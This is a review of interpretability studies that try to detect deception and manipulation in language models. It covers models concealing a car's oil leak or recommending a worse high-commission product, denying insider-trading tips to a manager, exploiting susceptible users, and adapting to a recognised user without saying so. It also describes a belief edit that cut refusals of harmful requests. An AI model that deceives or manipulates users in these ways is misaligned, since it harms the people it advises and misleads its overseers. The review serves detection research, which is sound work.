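Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, put models in the position of the shopping assistant, where they know something the other party doesn't and gain by hiding it. They found that simple statistics of a model's attention partly predict the sentence in its reasoning where it commits to deceiving someone, even in a kind of task the predictor wasn't trained on. This is closer to detecting steering than the sycophancy and persuasion experiments, in which a user or a document influenced the model.

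### Five settings where deception pays

In one setting, a model sells a used car to a buyer who asks about possible faults. For example, the buyer of a pickup truck with 134,200 miles on it asks about oil spots underneath, and the seller knows of a serious oil leak. The seller writes a reply and also chooses whether to disclose or conceal the issue.

In another setting, a financial adviser recommends one product a month to an investor. The product with the highest commission always has the lowest expected return and the highest volatility. In one example, that product pays the adviser $3,500, while a municipal bond with more than twice the expected return pays $120. The other settings are a card game with bluffing, a maze whose guide earns money for every instruction, and a job negotiation in which the candidate can invent a better offer from elsewhere.

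Merrill and Srivastava could label every action from the known facts, without judging the wording. The seller deceives by choosing to conceal the fault, and the adviser by recommending the worst product. Neither prompt contains an instruction to deceive, but both come close. The adviser's prompt casts it as a "self-interested commission-based financial advisor" with the goal of maximising commissions, and the seller's prompt lists concealment as an option.

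The study used four open models that write out their reasoning before they act: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and three smaller models that DeepSeek trained to imitate its R1 model (Qwen-7B, Qwen-14B and Llama-8B). Merrill and Srivastava ran each model several times from the same starting point. When a model was honest in some runs and deceptive in others, they kept one example of each. This produced 100,000 pieces of reasoning, half of which ended in deception.

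### Finding the commitment point

To find where deception becomes likely, Merrill and Srivastava cut the reasoning off after a given sentence and had the model finish it 50 times. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, had used a similar method to find the sentences that matter most when a model solves a maths problem. If $\hat p(k)$ is the share of the 50 continuations from sentence *k* that end in deception, the effect of that sentence is

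$$\Delta_k = \hat p(k) - \hat p(k-1)$$

A sentence is a commitment point if $\Delta_k$ is above 0.3, and an honest commitment point if $\Delta_k$ is below −0.3. With 50 continuations, the standard error of the difference is at most about 0.10, so chance would rarely produce a change this large between two given sentences.

In one example, the adviser wavers between the client's interests and its own commission, then concludes that "the advisor should recommend Option 2", the high-commission product. Suppose 10 of the 50 continuations from before that sentence were deceptive, and 35 of the 50 from after it. Then $\Delta_k$ is 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50, and the sentence is a commitment point.

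People can usually recognise these sentences. Merrill and Srivastava showed online workers 100 short extracts from reasoning that ended in deception. A majority of workers predicted deception in 26.1% of cases when the extract stopped just before the commitment point, and in 78.7% when it included that point. Because every example ended in deception, the test does not show how often people would wrongly suspect an honest model.

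### The seller and the adviser

The models varied a lot in how often their reasoning contained a commitment point. The table gives the share of deceptive examples with a commitment point and the share of honest examples with an honest commitment point.

| Model | Seller, deceptive | Seller, honest | Adviser, deceptive | Adviser, honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 78.3% | 43.9% | 31.4% | 29.6% |
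| Qwen-7B | 42.2% | 42.0% | 64.5% | 12.6% |
| Qwen-14B | 27.7% | 48.1% | 26.0% | 57.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 14.5% | 80.1% | 2.2% | 78.6% |

When GPT-OSS-20B deceived the investor, its reasoning almost never had a commitment point, but when it was honest, its reasoning usually had an honest commitment point. One possible reason is that the model leaned toward the high-commission product before it started to reason. If 80% of continuations are deceptive at the start, the rate can rise by only 20 percentage points, which is too little for a commitment point unless the rate dips first. In an honest example with the same starting rate, the rate has to fall by 80 points.

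This limits what a predictor of commitment points can find. A shopping assistant that exploits every anxious customer never wavers, so its reasoning may contain no commitment point. The study also kept only starting points from which the model had been sometimes honest and sometimes deceptive, which excludes cases where it deceived every time.

### What the attention features measure

For each sentence, Merrill and Srivastava recorded every head's attention weights from the last token. They turned these weights into three groups of features.

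Grounding features measure where the current sentence draws from. The main one compares the average attention per token on the current sentence, $\bar A(C)$, with the average on some earlier part of the text, $\bar A(E)$:

$$G = \frac{\bar A(C)}{\bar A(C) + \bar A(E)}$$

Suppose the current sentence has 15 tokens with a total weight of 0.30, and the 300 earlier tokens share the remaining 0.70. The average weights per token are 0.020 and 0.0023, so *G* is about 0.90.

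Concentration features measure whether attention to earlier text is spread widely or falls on a few tokens, for example by the share of attention that goes to the most attended token. Change features measure how much any of these quantities has changed since the previous sentence, or how far it is from its highest or lowest value so far.

For each feature, Merrill and Srivastava calculated the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum over heads and layers. They then trained a classifier made of many small decision trees to pick out the commitment points.

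None of these features depends on the meaning of the attended words. Attention to the commission counts the same as attention to the client's wish for a safe investment if both are in the same part of the text. The classifier therefore can't rely on whether the adviser attends to money, which makes it quite different from a search for heads that attend to "anxious".

Attention sinks may also weaken the concentration features, because the most attended token in the earlier text will often just be the sink.

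### Scores on an unfamiliar setting

Merrill and Srivastava trained the classifier on four settings and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this for each setting. The table gives the average AUROC for finding deceptive commitment points, except in the last row.

| Features | GPT-OSS-20B | Llama-8B | Qwen-7B | Qwen-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts, current sentence | 0.482 | 0.491 | 0.544 | 0.542 |
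| Activations, last layer | 0.645 | 0.705 | 0.714 | 0.653 |
| Attention, all features | 0.673 | 0.641 | 0.729 | 0.707 |
| Attention, grounding only | 0.672 | 0.648 | 0.721 | 0.693 |
| Attention, concentration only | 0.628 | 0.573 | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Attention and activations | 0.708 | 0.701 | 0.755 | 0.728 |
| Attention, for honest commitment points | 0.711 | 0.660 | 0.666 | 0.705 |

Attention predicted deception better than activations did on three of the four models, and combining the two usually helped. Predictions from word counts were close to guessing. Predictors trained on attention from only one setting still scored between 0.618 and 0.688 on the others.

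Merrill and Srivastava don't report separate scores for the seller and the adviser, but the standard error for Qwen-7B's attention score is only 0.009. If that reflects the variation between the five settings, no setting's score can be more than about 0.04 from the average of 0.729. By the same reasoning, a setting's score for GPT-OSS-20B could differ from that model's average by almost 0.10, so its score for the seller or the adviser could be below 0.6.

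The scores show that attention carries some information about commitment points that transfers between tasks, but they are weaker evidence that attention is the best source of that information.

The activations came only from the last layer, while the attention features came from every layer. The last layer mainly prepares the next token, and other studies have found more useful information in earlier layers. In Gemma-3-4B, for instance, Genadi and colleagues' probe for sycophancy was most accurate at layer 15. A fairer comparison would include both activations from the middle layers and linear probes trained to detect deception.

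The text baseline was also weak. A classifier that counts words and word pairs learns about cards in one setting and commissions in another, which would explain why it fails on a third. The online workers could usually tell where the reasoning was heading after the commitment point, without training on thousands of examples. A strong language model could presumably do so too, but Merrill and Srivastava didn't test one. Anyone who can record the attention behind a model's reasoning can also read the reasoning, so attention is useful only if it adds something the text doesn't provide.

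Attention would be more useful for a model whose reasoning is missing or misleading, as the therapy chatbot's was in the 2024 feedback experiment. But all the features come from written reasoning, and nobody has shown that they work on an assistant that replies directly.

### Position in the text

Part of the score could come from where commitment points occur. On average, the first one comes 57% to 67% of the way through the reasoning, depending on the model. Some of the attention features also depend on position. In the example above, if the earlier text grows from 300 to 600 tokens and keeps the same total weight, *G* rises from about 0.90 to 0.94, even though the model's attention to the current sentence has not changed.

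Ranking sentences by position alone could give an AUROC of roughly 0.67 for Qwen-7B, compared with 0.729 for attention. The AUROC for position is the chance that a commitment point comes later in the reasoning than some other sentence. If the other sentences were spread evenly from start to finish, that chance would equal the average relative position of the commitment points. The true figure is probably lower, because the study tested more sentences near the largest jump than elsewhere. A baseline using only position and sentence length would have shown whether attention adds anything beyond them.

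The honest commitment points suggest that position is not the whole explanation. In GPT-OSS-20B, they come 52.5% of the way through on average, so position alone should do little better than guessing, but attention scored 0.711.

### Deciding and deceiving

Attention features detected honest commitment points about as well as deceptive ones, scoring between 0.660 and 0.711 for honest points and between 0.641 and 0.729 for deceptive points. The features may therefore detect that a model is committing to a decision, whether or not that decision is to deceive.

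In an example from the card game that fits this explanation, the commitment point begins "Putting it all together, I think the best course of action is", and the model's attention shifts there toward the text it has just written. The shift itself isn't deceptive. An assistant that has just decided to recommend the cheaper coat would probably sum up its reasoning the same way.

We still need to test whether attention can distinguish deceptive commitment points from honest ones. Merrill and Srivastava trained a separate classifier for each kind and don't report how well attention separates the two. If it can't, a detector based on attention would flag every commitment point, and most of those in ordinary sales conversations are probably honest.

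The classifier uses attention from the last token of the commitment sentence, when the model has already written its decision. It can still give a warning before the customer sees the reply, but it doesn't show that attention revealed the decision any earlier.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) shows why there may be nothing to detect before a commitment point. When a model is asked to choose a number secretly from a list and reply only "DONE", it ends up in the same state in every run with that transcript, so no particular choice exists yet. When Shkolnikov had the model pick an option at random and left that choice in the text, the model stuck to it in about 99% of continuations. Some commitment points may arise similarly, from a sentence that the model happened to write and then followed.

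Bogdan and colleagues give another reason not to expect too much of attention. In Qwen-14B, one of the models Merrill and Srivastava used, they identified heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences. The attention a sentence received from these heads correlated at only 0.22 with its measured influence on later sentences. When they blocked all attention to a sentence and recorded how later ones changed, the changes correlated at 0.20 with the influence measured by resampling, or 0.34 for sentences close together.

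### Attribution patching

Merrill and Srivastava also tested whether particular heads help produce the deceptive sentence. They took the reasoning up to a commitment point and continued it with either the deceptive sentence or an honest one that the model had written from the same place. They could then use activation patching to swap a head's output from the honest version into the deceptive one.

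GPT-OSS-20B has 1,536 heads, and testing each one at every commitment point would take a great many runs. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from a gradient. For head *h*, the estimate is

$$A_h \approx \sum_j \big(z^{H}_{h,j} - z^{D}_{h,j}\big) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial z^{D}_{h,j}}$$

Here $z^{D}_{h,j}$ and $z^{H}_{h,j}$ are the head's outputs at token *j* in the deceptive and honest versions, and *m* is the average negative log-probability of the tokens in the deceptive sentence. A positive estimate means the swap should make the sentence less likely.

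Suppose a head's output at one token is (0.1, 0.3) in the deceptive version and (0.5, −0.2) in the honest version, and the gradient is (0.2, −0.1). The estimated change is 0.4 × 0.2 + (−0.5) × (−0.1) = 0.13, which would lower the typical probability of a token by about 12%.

Attribution patching assumes that the effect grows linearly from a tiny change to a full swap. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) found that the method recovered known circuits better than a slower one on two of three tasks, even though its individual estimates were poor. In a small model that completes Python code, the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects and were about twice the correct size.

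Saturation is one source of error, as it is for gradient times input. When a head gives nearly all its weight to one token, a small change in a query or key barely changes the weight, even if a full swap would redirect the head. *AtP* (2024) traces many missed components to this problem and largely corrects it by calculating the change in the attention weights exactly.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that most of the error comes from the way later parts of the network respond to a change. They add the next term of the approximation:

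$$\text{effect} \approx \nabla m \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\, \delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference between the two outputs, and the matrix *H* describes how the gradient changes. Across 14 combinations of model and task, the average error for the five most important components was between 7% and 69% of the full range of effects. The extra term reduced the error in all but one case. In GPT-2, one head ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching.

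These errors matter less in Merrill and Srivastava's study because they used the estimates only to rank heads and then measured the effect of real swaps. A poor ranking could make them miss important heads, but it couldn't create a false effect.

### Swapping the outputs of a few heads

They used only the card game to choose heads, taking the smallest set that at least halved the probability of the deceptive sentence in a validation sample. The sets contained 8 to 128 heads. They used the same heads in the other settings. The table gives the average reduction in the probability of each token of the deceptive sentence.

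| Model | Heads swapped | Reduction in new settings | Random heads | Chosen heads, outputs from other deceptive sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 8 (0.8%) | 30.7% | 3.1% | 21.0% |
| Qwen-14B | 64 (3.3%) | 48.2% | 11.4% | 20.6% |
| Qwen-7B | 32 (4.1%) | 52.8% | 12.6% | 18.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 128 (8.3%) | 77.3% | 28.8% | 69.1% |

The chosen heads clearly matter more than random ones, but it is less certain that they carry information specific to deception. For the last column, Merrill and Srivastava replaced the same heads' outputs with outputs from unrelated deceptive sentences. In GPT-OSS-20B, this had nearly as large an effect as using outputs from an honest sentence, so most of the reduction in that model seems to come from disrupting the heads, regardless of which outputs are used. The evidence that the heads carry information specific to deception is stronger for the two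 Qwen models.

Even in those models, the honest outputs may have worked for a reason that has little to do with honesty. The measure is the probability of one exact sentence. Heads processing a different sentence help predict that other sentence's next word, so their outputs make the original wording less likely whatever either sentence is about. A useful control would take the outputs from another deceptive sentence that the model wrote from the same starting point. If those outputs lowered the probability just as much, the heads would carry the wording rather than the decision to deceive.

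The percentages also need careful interpretation because they apply to each token and compound over a sentence. A 50% reduction per token makes an 18-token sentence about 260,000 times less likely. A 12.6% reduction, the result for random heads in Qwen-7B, still makes it about 11 times less likely. The model could still deceive using different wording.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, identify a further problem with choosing parts of a network for their large effects. The effects of separate parts of a model's state approximately add up to the effect of the whole, so some parts can have a larger effect than the whole if the others push the other way. For example, if swapping three heads separately changes a score by −3, −2 and +4, swapping all three lowers it by about 1, but swapping only the first two lowers it by about 5. Merrill and Srivastava selected heads for their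 large effects and do not compare them with a swap of every head, so the size of the reduction does not show how much of the difference between honesty and deception these heads normally carry.

The effect was smaller in a test of behaviour. In Qwen-7B, Merrill and Srivastava used activation addition to push the 32 chosen heads toward their average honest output for the first 50 tokens after the cut. Over ten starting points in each setting, the share of continuations that ended in deception fell from 63.0% to 51.9%. The model could return to deception once the push stopped, so a longer intervention might reduce deception further.

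None of these experiments changed an attention pattern in the chosen heads. A swap replaces a head's whole output, and the head could have attended to the same tokens in both versions. The result doesn't show that the attention features from the first half of the study cause deception, or even that those features describe the swapped heads. Copying only the attention weights, as Sun and colleagues did, would be a more direct test. Freezing every later attention pattern, as Tanyel and Ayvaz do, and measuring how much of the swaps' effect disappears would show whether the swaps work by changing where later heads attend.

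### Blocking attention to an instruction to lie

In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) intervened on attention in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using prompts such as "Tell a lie. What is the capital of Australia?" The chat format inserts a few contentless tokens between the question and the answer, and the model seems to prepare its lie at those tokens. The model became worse at lying when the researchers blocked attention from these tokens to either the subject of the question (around layer 10) or the instruction to lie (around layers 11 and 12).

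This shows that attention carries the instruction to the place where the model uses it. But a model that can't access an instruction to lie would presumably tell the truth, just as one that can't access an instruction to write in French would write in English. We learn little from this result about a model that deceives because deception is advantageous.

Huan and colleagues also set 12 of the model's 1,024 attention heads to zero, which lowered the rate of false answers to about the rate of ordinary mistakes. They had chosen these heads because zeroing them reduced false answers on prompts that asked for lies.

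They did study a model playing a salesperson with an incentive to mislead, in three-round conversations with a simulated buyer, but they used activation addition instead of blocking attention. Pushing the model toward honesty usually reduced its sales, but at a given level of honesty it sold more than a model whose honesty they had adjusted through the prompt.

### Deceptive acts and manipulative intent

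Merrill and Srivastava acknowledge that their labels record actions, not intent. In the maze, any move off the shortest path counts as deceptive, even if the guide made a mistake. The adviser's label is better, since the product the adviser must avoid is worse for the client on both return and volatility, but the adviser could still recommend it by misreading the table. The seller chooses an action whose name means concealment, which is the clearest sign of a deliberate choice in the three settings. That choice still doesn't show that the model picked its words for their effect on what the buyer would believe.

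Shkolnikov tested that link directly. In a fictional trading firm, a model has traded on inside information and must report to a manager, Amy. The preference for denying the tip was higher when Amy didn't already know about it than when she did, by 33 percentage points in Gemma 4 26B and 13 points in Qwen 3.6 27B. This difference came almost entirely from positively worded questions, where it was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen, compared with 8 points and 1 point for negatively worded questions.

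Whether a lie could mislead someone sometimes affects these models, though the effect depends heavily on the wording. The same change would improve the car experiment. The seller's prompt could include the fact that the buyer has already read an inspection report listing the oil leak. If concealment became rare and the attention signal weakened too, the signal would be somehow connected to misleading the buyer. If the signal stayed the same, it would more likely reflect the act of deciding.

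The adviser's self-interested role raises another doubt, because a model given a greedy role may partly imitate a dishonest character instead of working out what serves its goal. Shkolnikov found tentative evidence of this by giving the trading model the goal of maximising returns, then varying whether denying the tip would keep the profits or lose them. The goal made denial more common by 12 points in Gemma and 9 in Qwen when denial would keep the profits, and by 3 and 4 points even when it would lose them. These results are exploratory, because the models did not always register the stakes correctly.

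A signal learned from models playing dishonest advisers might be absent in a model that learned to steer users during training and does so without being prompted to. A detector that relies on that signal could then miss the steering, even though the bad advice may harm the client just as much.

### What a score of 0.73 means in practice

The best attention-only score was 0.729. To turn it into a detection rate, suppose that the detector's scores for deceptive and other cases follow normal distributions with the same spread. An AUROC of 0.73 then means that the two averages are about 0.87 standard deviations apart. If the threshold allows false alarms in 5% of harmless cases, the share of deceptive cases caught is

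$$1 - \Phi\big(1.645 - \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(0.73)\big) = 1 - \Phi(0.78) \approx 0.22$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The detector would miss nearly four in five.

If 100 of 10,000 cases were deceptive, it would catch about 22 of them and raise 495 false alarms, so about 4% of its alarms would be correct. The best combination of attention and activations, with an AUROC of 0.755, would catch 25% of the deceptive cases, and about 5% of its alarms would be correct.

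Detection would be worse for whole replies, because Merrill and Srivastava's scores apply to single sentences of reasoning. As a seller, Qwen-7B writes about 30 sentences of reasoning before each reply. With a 5% false alarm rate per sentence, 79% of honest replies would trigger at least one alarm if errors were independent. Limiting false alarms to 5% of replies would require a threshold so strict that the detector would catch only about 2% of commitment points. Errors in neighbouring sentences are probably correlated, so the real figures would be less extreme.

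False alarms would do less harm if the response to them were mild. Merrill and Srivastava suggest discarding the suspicious sentence and having the model write another before it continues. This would delay an honest model only slightly, but it would still leave most deceptive sentences in place.

A weak detector could also help an auditor compare whole systems. If each conversation gets a single score at the same threshold, an honest assistant would trigger an alarm in 5% of conversations, and one that deceives customers half the time would do so in about 13%. A few hundred conversations with each would be enough to show the difference. The auditor would first need to measure how often an honest assistant triggers the alarm in that shop, which requires conversations already known to be honest.

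## Linear probes on persuasive conversations

Merrill and Srivastava's attention features don't capture what the attended words mean. Linear probes use activations, which do, so a researcher can train a probe to recognise, for example, an emotional appeal or a customer who is giving way. In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) trained probes for three properties of a conversation: whether the persuasion succeeds, which kind of appeal the persuader uses, and the other person's personality.

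### Training on scripted conversations

Llama-3.2-3B reads a transcript. After each turn, a probe takes the vector $h$ from the residual stream at layer 26 and computes

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

The matrix $W$ has one row of weights for each class, $b$ adds a constant to each class's score, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. One probe separates successful from unsuccessful persuasion, and another separates appeals to logic, emotion and credibility. Five more classify the person as high or low on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

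Jaipersaud and colleagues had GPT-4o write about 100 training examples per class. In one, a teacher urges a school principal to adopt a new teaching method. The instructions specified that the principal should begin sceptical and become more and more convinced, so the label comes from the instructions. Because $h$ has 3,072 coordinates, each probe has thousands of parameters but only a few hundred training examples. It could fit those examples without learning anything general, so the tests on other conversations are essential.

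The first test set, DailyPersuasion, contains synthetic dialogues between GPT-4 characters, typically ten turns long. The second, PersuasionForGood, contains conversations of about 20 turns between people, one of whom asks the other to donate part of their study payment to Save the Children. Most persuasion attempts in both sets succeed, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 write extra failed ones.

### When the probe detects success

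On 186 synthetic dialogues, the success probe did poorly for most of the conversation, then reached an AUROC of 1.0 at the second-to-last turn. On 401 charity conversations, its AUROC was low for the first seven turns, peaked at turns 8, 10 and 12, and fell again near the end.

These peaks occur where people state their decisions. GPT-4.1 usually identified the last turn of the synthetic dialogues, and a turn around the middle of the human ones, as the point where the person was persuaded. Deleting "No" or "Not" from a refusal also strongly changed the probe's output. The probe therefore seems to detect a decision that the person has already stated. A shop that used such a probe to detect sales pressure would get its clearest signal after the customer had agreed to buy.

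The extra failures could have inflated the scores on the charity conversations, since a probe might learn to tell GPT-4.1's writing from a person's. But then the scores should have been high from the first turns, and they were low there. A subtler problem is that GPT-4.1's invented refusals may be more explicit than real ones.

The probe also classified single replies in the synthetic dialogues with 91% accuracy and whole dialogues with 95%. The 95% is less impressive because most of those dialogues ended in success, so a probe that always predicted success would also have scored well.

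### Probing and prompting

Asking Llama-3.2-3B directly whether the persuasion had worked gave nearly the same peak AUROC as the probe, at about the same turns. The main advantage of using the probe to detect successful persuasion is therefore that it takes less compute.

One pass through a transcript produces the activations for every turn, because each position depends only on earlier text. The success probe then needs about 6,000 multiplications per turn, whereas Llama needs about three billion to process a single token. Prompting also requires a separate question after every turn. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes the same saving in computation as central to proposals for misuse detectors that reuse a model's activations instead of having a second model read the whole output.

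When Jaipersaud and colleagues timed the probes, they left out the time needed to run Llama over the transcript because they assumed the activations already existed. That assumption is reasonable for a company probing its own chatbot as it writes, but an auditor who has only transcripts would have to run Llama over them first.

For personality, no method was consistently best. The researchers converted each probability into a score from 1 to 5 and compared it with the person's questionnaire result. The probe was most accurate on extraversion, while prompting Llama was most accurate on conscientiousness. All the methods had smaller errors on agreeableness than on extraversion, which the paper takes as a sign that agreeableness is easier to see in text. It could also mean that participants differed less in agreeableness, in which case guessing the average would also give small errors.

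The probe seemed better than prompting at identifying appeals, but this is the weakest comparison of the three. GPT-4 and a human annotator agreed poorly about which appeals the charity conversations contained, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.33. Kappa corrects the observed agreement $p_o$ for the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

If both labellers had used the three labels equally often, chance agreement would be 33%, and a kappa of 0.33 would mean they agreed on only about 55% of cases.

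Jaipersaud and colleagues therefore measured how closely each method matched GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, and the probe was closer on most turns. But GPT-4.1-nano isn't a reliable standard, since it apparently counted greetings as emotional appeals. The comparison also used each method's average over all conversations, so if one conversation relied on emotion and another on credibility, a probe that swapped the two would still match the average perfectly.

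### Friendly refusals and neutral questions

In one charity conversation, the probe's estimated probability of success fell sharply when the person wrote "I just can't see doing that" and "I choose my own charities independently". It then jumped at the last two turns, when the pair wished each other a good day, because the probe misclassified politeness as agreement.

The training data probably explain this error. The scripted conversations began without small talk and ended at the decision, so they included few friendly goodbyes after a refusal. A customer who says "No thanks, have a lovely evening" could cause a false alarm for the same reason.

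The agreeableness probe made the opposite mistake. Its score dropped when a person who later donated asked, "Would you be able to provide me some information to have a further look?" It seems to have scored a request for information as resistance.

A stable personality trait shouldn't change because of one question, so the probe must be responding at least partly to momentary mood. The same problem also affects the study's finding that low agreeableness or high neuroticism at turns 3 to 5 identified many of the people who would refuse. In the paper's example of an unsuccessful attempt, neuroticism was highest at turns 2 to 5, when the person was already explaining that money was tight, so the personality probes may have detected the refusal itself.

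### The reader and the writer

Llama-3.2-3B wrote none of the test conversations. Its activations depend only on the transcript, so the probes can't reveal anything about the persuader that couldn't be inferred from the text.

Suppose two shopping assistants both write "Stock is nearly gone, so order tonight." One has checked the warehouse and wants to save the customer from disappointment, and the other is working for a commission. If the rest of the transcript is the same, Llama computes the same activations for both, so every probe gives them the same score. More training data or a larger reading model wouldn't help distinguish them.

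The charity conversations contain a human version of this problem. After several refusals, one persuader wrote that "one of the children in this group is my child". A probe could label this an emotional appeal, but the label would be the same whether the statement was true or invented.

The success probe doesn't measure influence either, because people can agree without having changed their minds. One participant wanted to help unlucky children "as much as possible" before the persuader had named the charity, and eventually gave a dollar. Measuring influence would require comparing participants with similar people who had a different conversation.

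Jaipersaud and colleagues expect probes to be most useful on the model doing the persuading. Its activations could hold information that never appears in the text, such as the operator's instructions. But a probe trained on the outcomes of scripted conversations would still respond to signs of agreement. To detect a hidden aim, it would need training examples labelled by aim, as in the research on deception probes.

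### The 2024 dashboard

A model that exploits only susceptible users has to distinguish them from other users, as the therapy chatbot in the 2024 feedback experiment did. Information about the user is therefore a natural target for probes. Unlike the persuader's aim, this information concerns the model whose activations the researcher reads.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for information about the user in Llama2-Chat-13B's activations. They had language models write 13,900 conversations with users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. After the user's last message, they added "I think the age of this user is", or the same sentence for another trait, and trained probes on the activations at the final word.

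They also used activation addition to change the trait. They then gave GPT-4 pairs of answers produced with opposite settings, such as high and low status, and asked it to match each answer to its setting. Random guessing would be right half the time. Vectors from a second set of probes, trained without the added sentence, worked better than those from the first.

| Result | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
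|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the reading probes | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Correct matches, reading vectors | 90% | 80% | 87% | 93% |
| Correct matches, second set of vectors | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

Some changes were troubling. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's status to low, it said there were no direct flights.

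Nineteen people then used a chatbot with a dashboard that showed the model's guesses about them. After six turns, the guesses about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because all 19 participants had degrees and nearly all were under 35. Guessing "adult, college-educated, female" for everybody would have been right 86% of the time, unless one of the two oldest participants was over 64.

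A probe's wrong guess about a user could still be informative when it seemed to match the assumption behind the chatbot's answer. For example, one man found that the dashboard listed him as female while the chatbot was suggesting dresses.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, re-examined the accuracy of the reading probes. A classifier that only counted short sequences of words or characters in the conversations reached 92% to 98%, and none of the reading probes was clearly better. Garg proposes reporting how much of the remaining range a probe covers:

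$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

The floor is the score obtainable from simple features of the text alone, and the ceiling is the best possible score. With a floor of 0.96 and a ceiling of 1, a probe that scores 0.97 covers only a quarter of the range. Garg concludes that the accuracies neither show nor rule out that the model represents its users, since the invented users were written to reveal their traits. The changed answers are better evidence, because word counts cannot explain why altering an activation removes the direct flights from an answer.

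Jaipersaud and colleagues did not report a floor of this kind for their probes. This matters little if the probes are only used to label transcripts efficiently, but it matters for any claim about what Llama represents.

### Reading a model's own beliefs about the user

A more recent method does not use invented users. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B on about 58,000 prompts and conversations, nearly half of them from real chats. They asked each model multiple-choice questions about 13 user traits and used its answers as the labels. The traits included income, trust in AI and emotional state, which had options such as neutral, stressed and angry.

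The method compresses the model's activations into 128 numbers, then adds them to a copy of the model that hasn't seen the conversation:

$$v = A\,h_{\text{conversation}}, \qquad h'_{\text{copy}} = h_{\text{copy}} + B\,v$$

Training adjusts the matrices $A$ and $B$ until the copy answers questions about the user as the original did. The copy gets information about the user only through $v$, so researchers can use $v$ to read and edit what the model encodes about the user.

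For comparison, Holmov and colleagues imitated *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), which trains probes on users who introduce themselves. They put a cue about the user in front of ordinary requests and trained probes to recover the trait. The table gives macro-F1, an F1 score that weights every answer option equally.

| Probes trained on | Test | Llama-3.1 | Qwen3 | OLMo-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
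| Added cues | Added cues | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Added cues | Natural conversations | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Natural conversations | Added cues | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Natural conversations | Natural conversations | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

Probes trained on explicit cues were nearly perfect on similar examples but lost more than half of their score on natural conversations. Part of the drop may come from a change in the labels, which were the given cues in the first test and the model's own guesses in the second. But a detector for anxious customers would face the same change, because few customers state their traits in a standard sentence.

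Editing $v$ changed the models' beliefs. It switched Llama's answers about the chosen trait in 78% of cases, compared with 21% for an equally large edit to the uncompressed activations and 13% for a random one. The edits weren't very precise, since answers about other traits also switched 37% of the time.

Editing these beliefs can also change what the model does. Llama normally refused 98% of a set of harmful requests. When Holmov and colleagues moved its belief about the user's intent from adversarial towards benign, it refused 62% of them. Editing its belief about the user's gender had about the same small effect as a random edit.

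A method that relies on a list of traits can find only the traits on that list. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes an alternative that trains one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. The descriptions mentioned traits of the user, such as gender, without the model being given a list.

### Knowing the user without exploiting them

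A model may also adapt to a user without mentioning it in its written reasoning. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models the names and email addresses of 280 users. Claude Sonnet 5 was 7.3 percentage points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious when they came from Amanda Askell, who leads Claude's character training, than when they came from ordinary users. Across the main tests, only 0.84% of the responses they checked mentioned recognising the user. Zhong and colleagues found nothing obviously harmful in these shifts but warn that similar behaviour could lead to the manipulation of powerful people.

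Good advice also depends on a model of the user, so having one is not evidence of steering. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) gives the example of matching the depth of an answer to a user's stated expertise. A shopping assistant that knows a customer is short of money can use that knowledge to suggest either a cheaper coat or a line of credit.

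An adaptation can be harmful without serving a hidden goal. The claim about flights to Hawaii would mislead a poorer traveller, but the model may simply have learned to associate poorer travellers with cheaper routes. The experiment gives no evidence that the model gained from the claim or was trying to sell connecting flights.

The effects on people are also uncertain. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of the long-term effects of personalised models, covered only traits given to the model in its instructions, so it does not show how users respond when a model acts on traits it has inferred about them.

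### Probing the shopping assistant

Suppose the customer never writes "anxious" but asks three times whether the coat can be returned and whether payments can be spread out. An attention map could highlight those questions, but it wouldn't show what the assistant had inferred from them. A probe on the assistant's activations might detect an inference that the customer is stressed and has a low income.

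Probes for persuasion would also describe the exchange. The success probe's output should rise when the customer writes "All right, I'll order it tonight." The probe for appeals would be less helpful with "Stock is nearly gone", because it must classify every message as an appeal to logic, emotion or credibility and has no class for scarcity.

A linear probe's greatest advantage over an attention map is that a researcher can use it to edit the assistant's belief about the customer without changing the conversation. The researcher would change the customer's believed emotional state from stressed to neutral, then compare the probabilities of the sentence about stock and a neutral sentence, with and without the commission. If the edit reduced the pressure only when there was a commission, the assistant's belief would be combining with the operator's goal to help produce the pressure.

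Because edits spill over into other traits, the researcher would also have to check whether the edit had changed the assistant's estimate of the customer's income. If the assistant now estimated that the customer was rich, this might explain the drop in pressure instead of anxiety.

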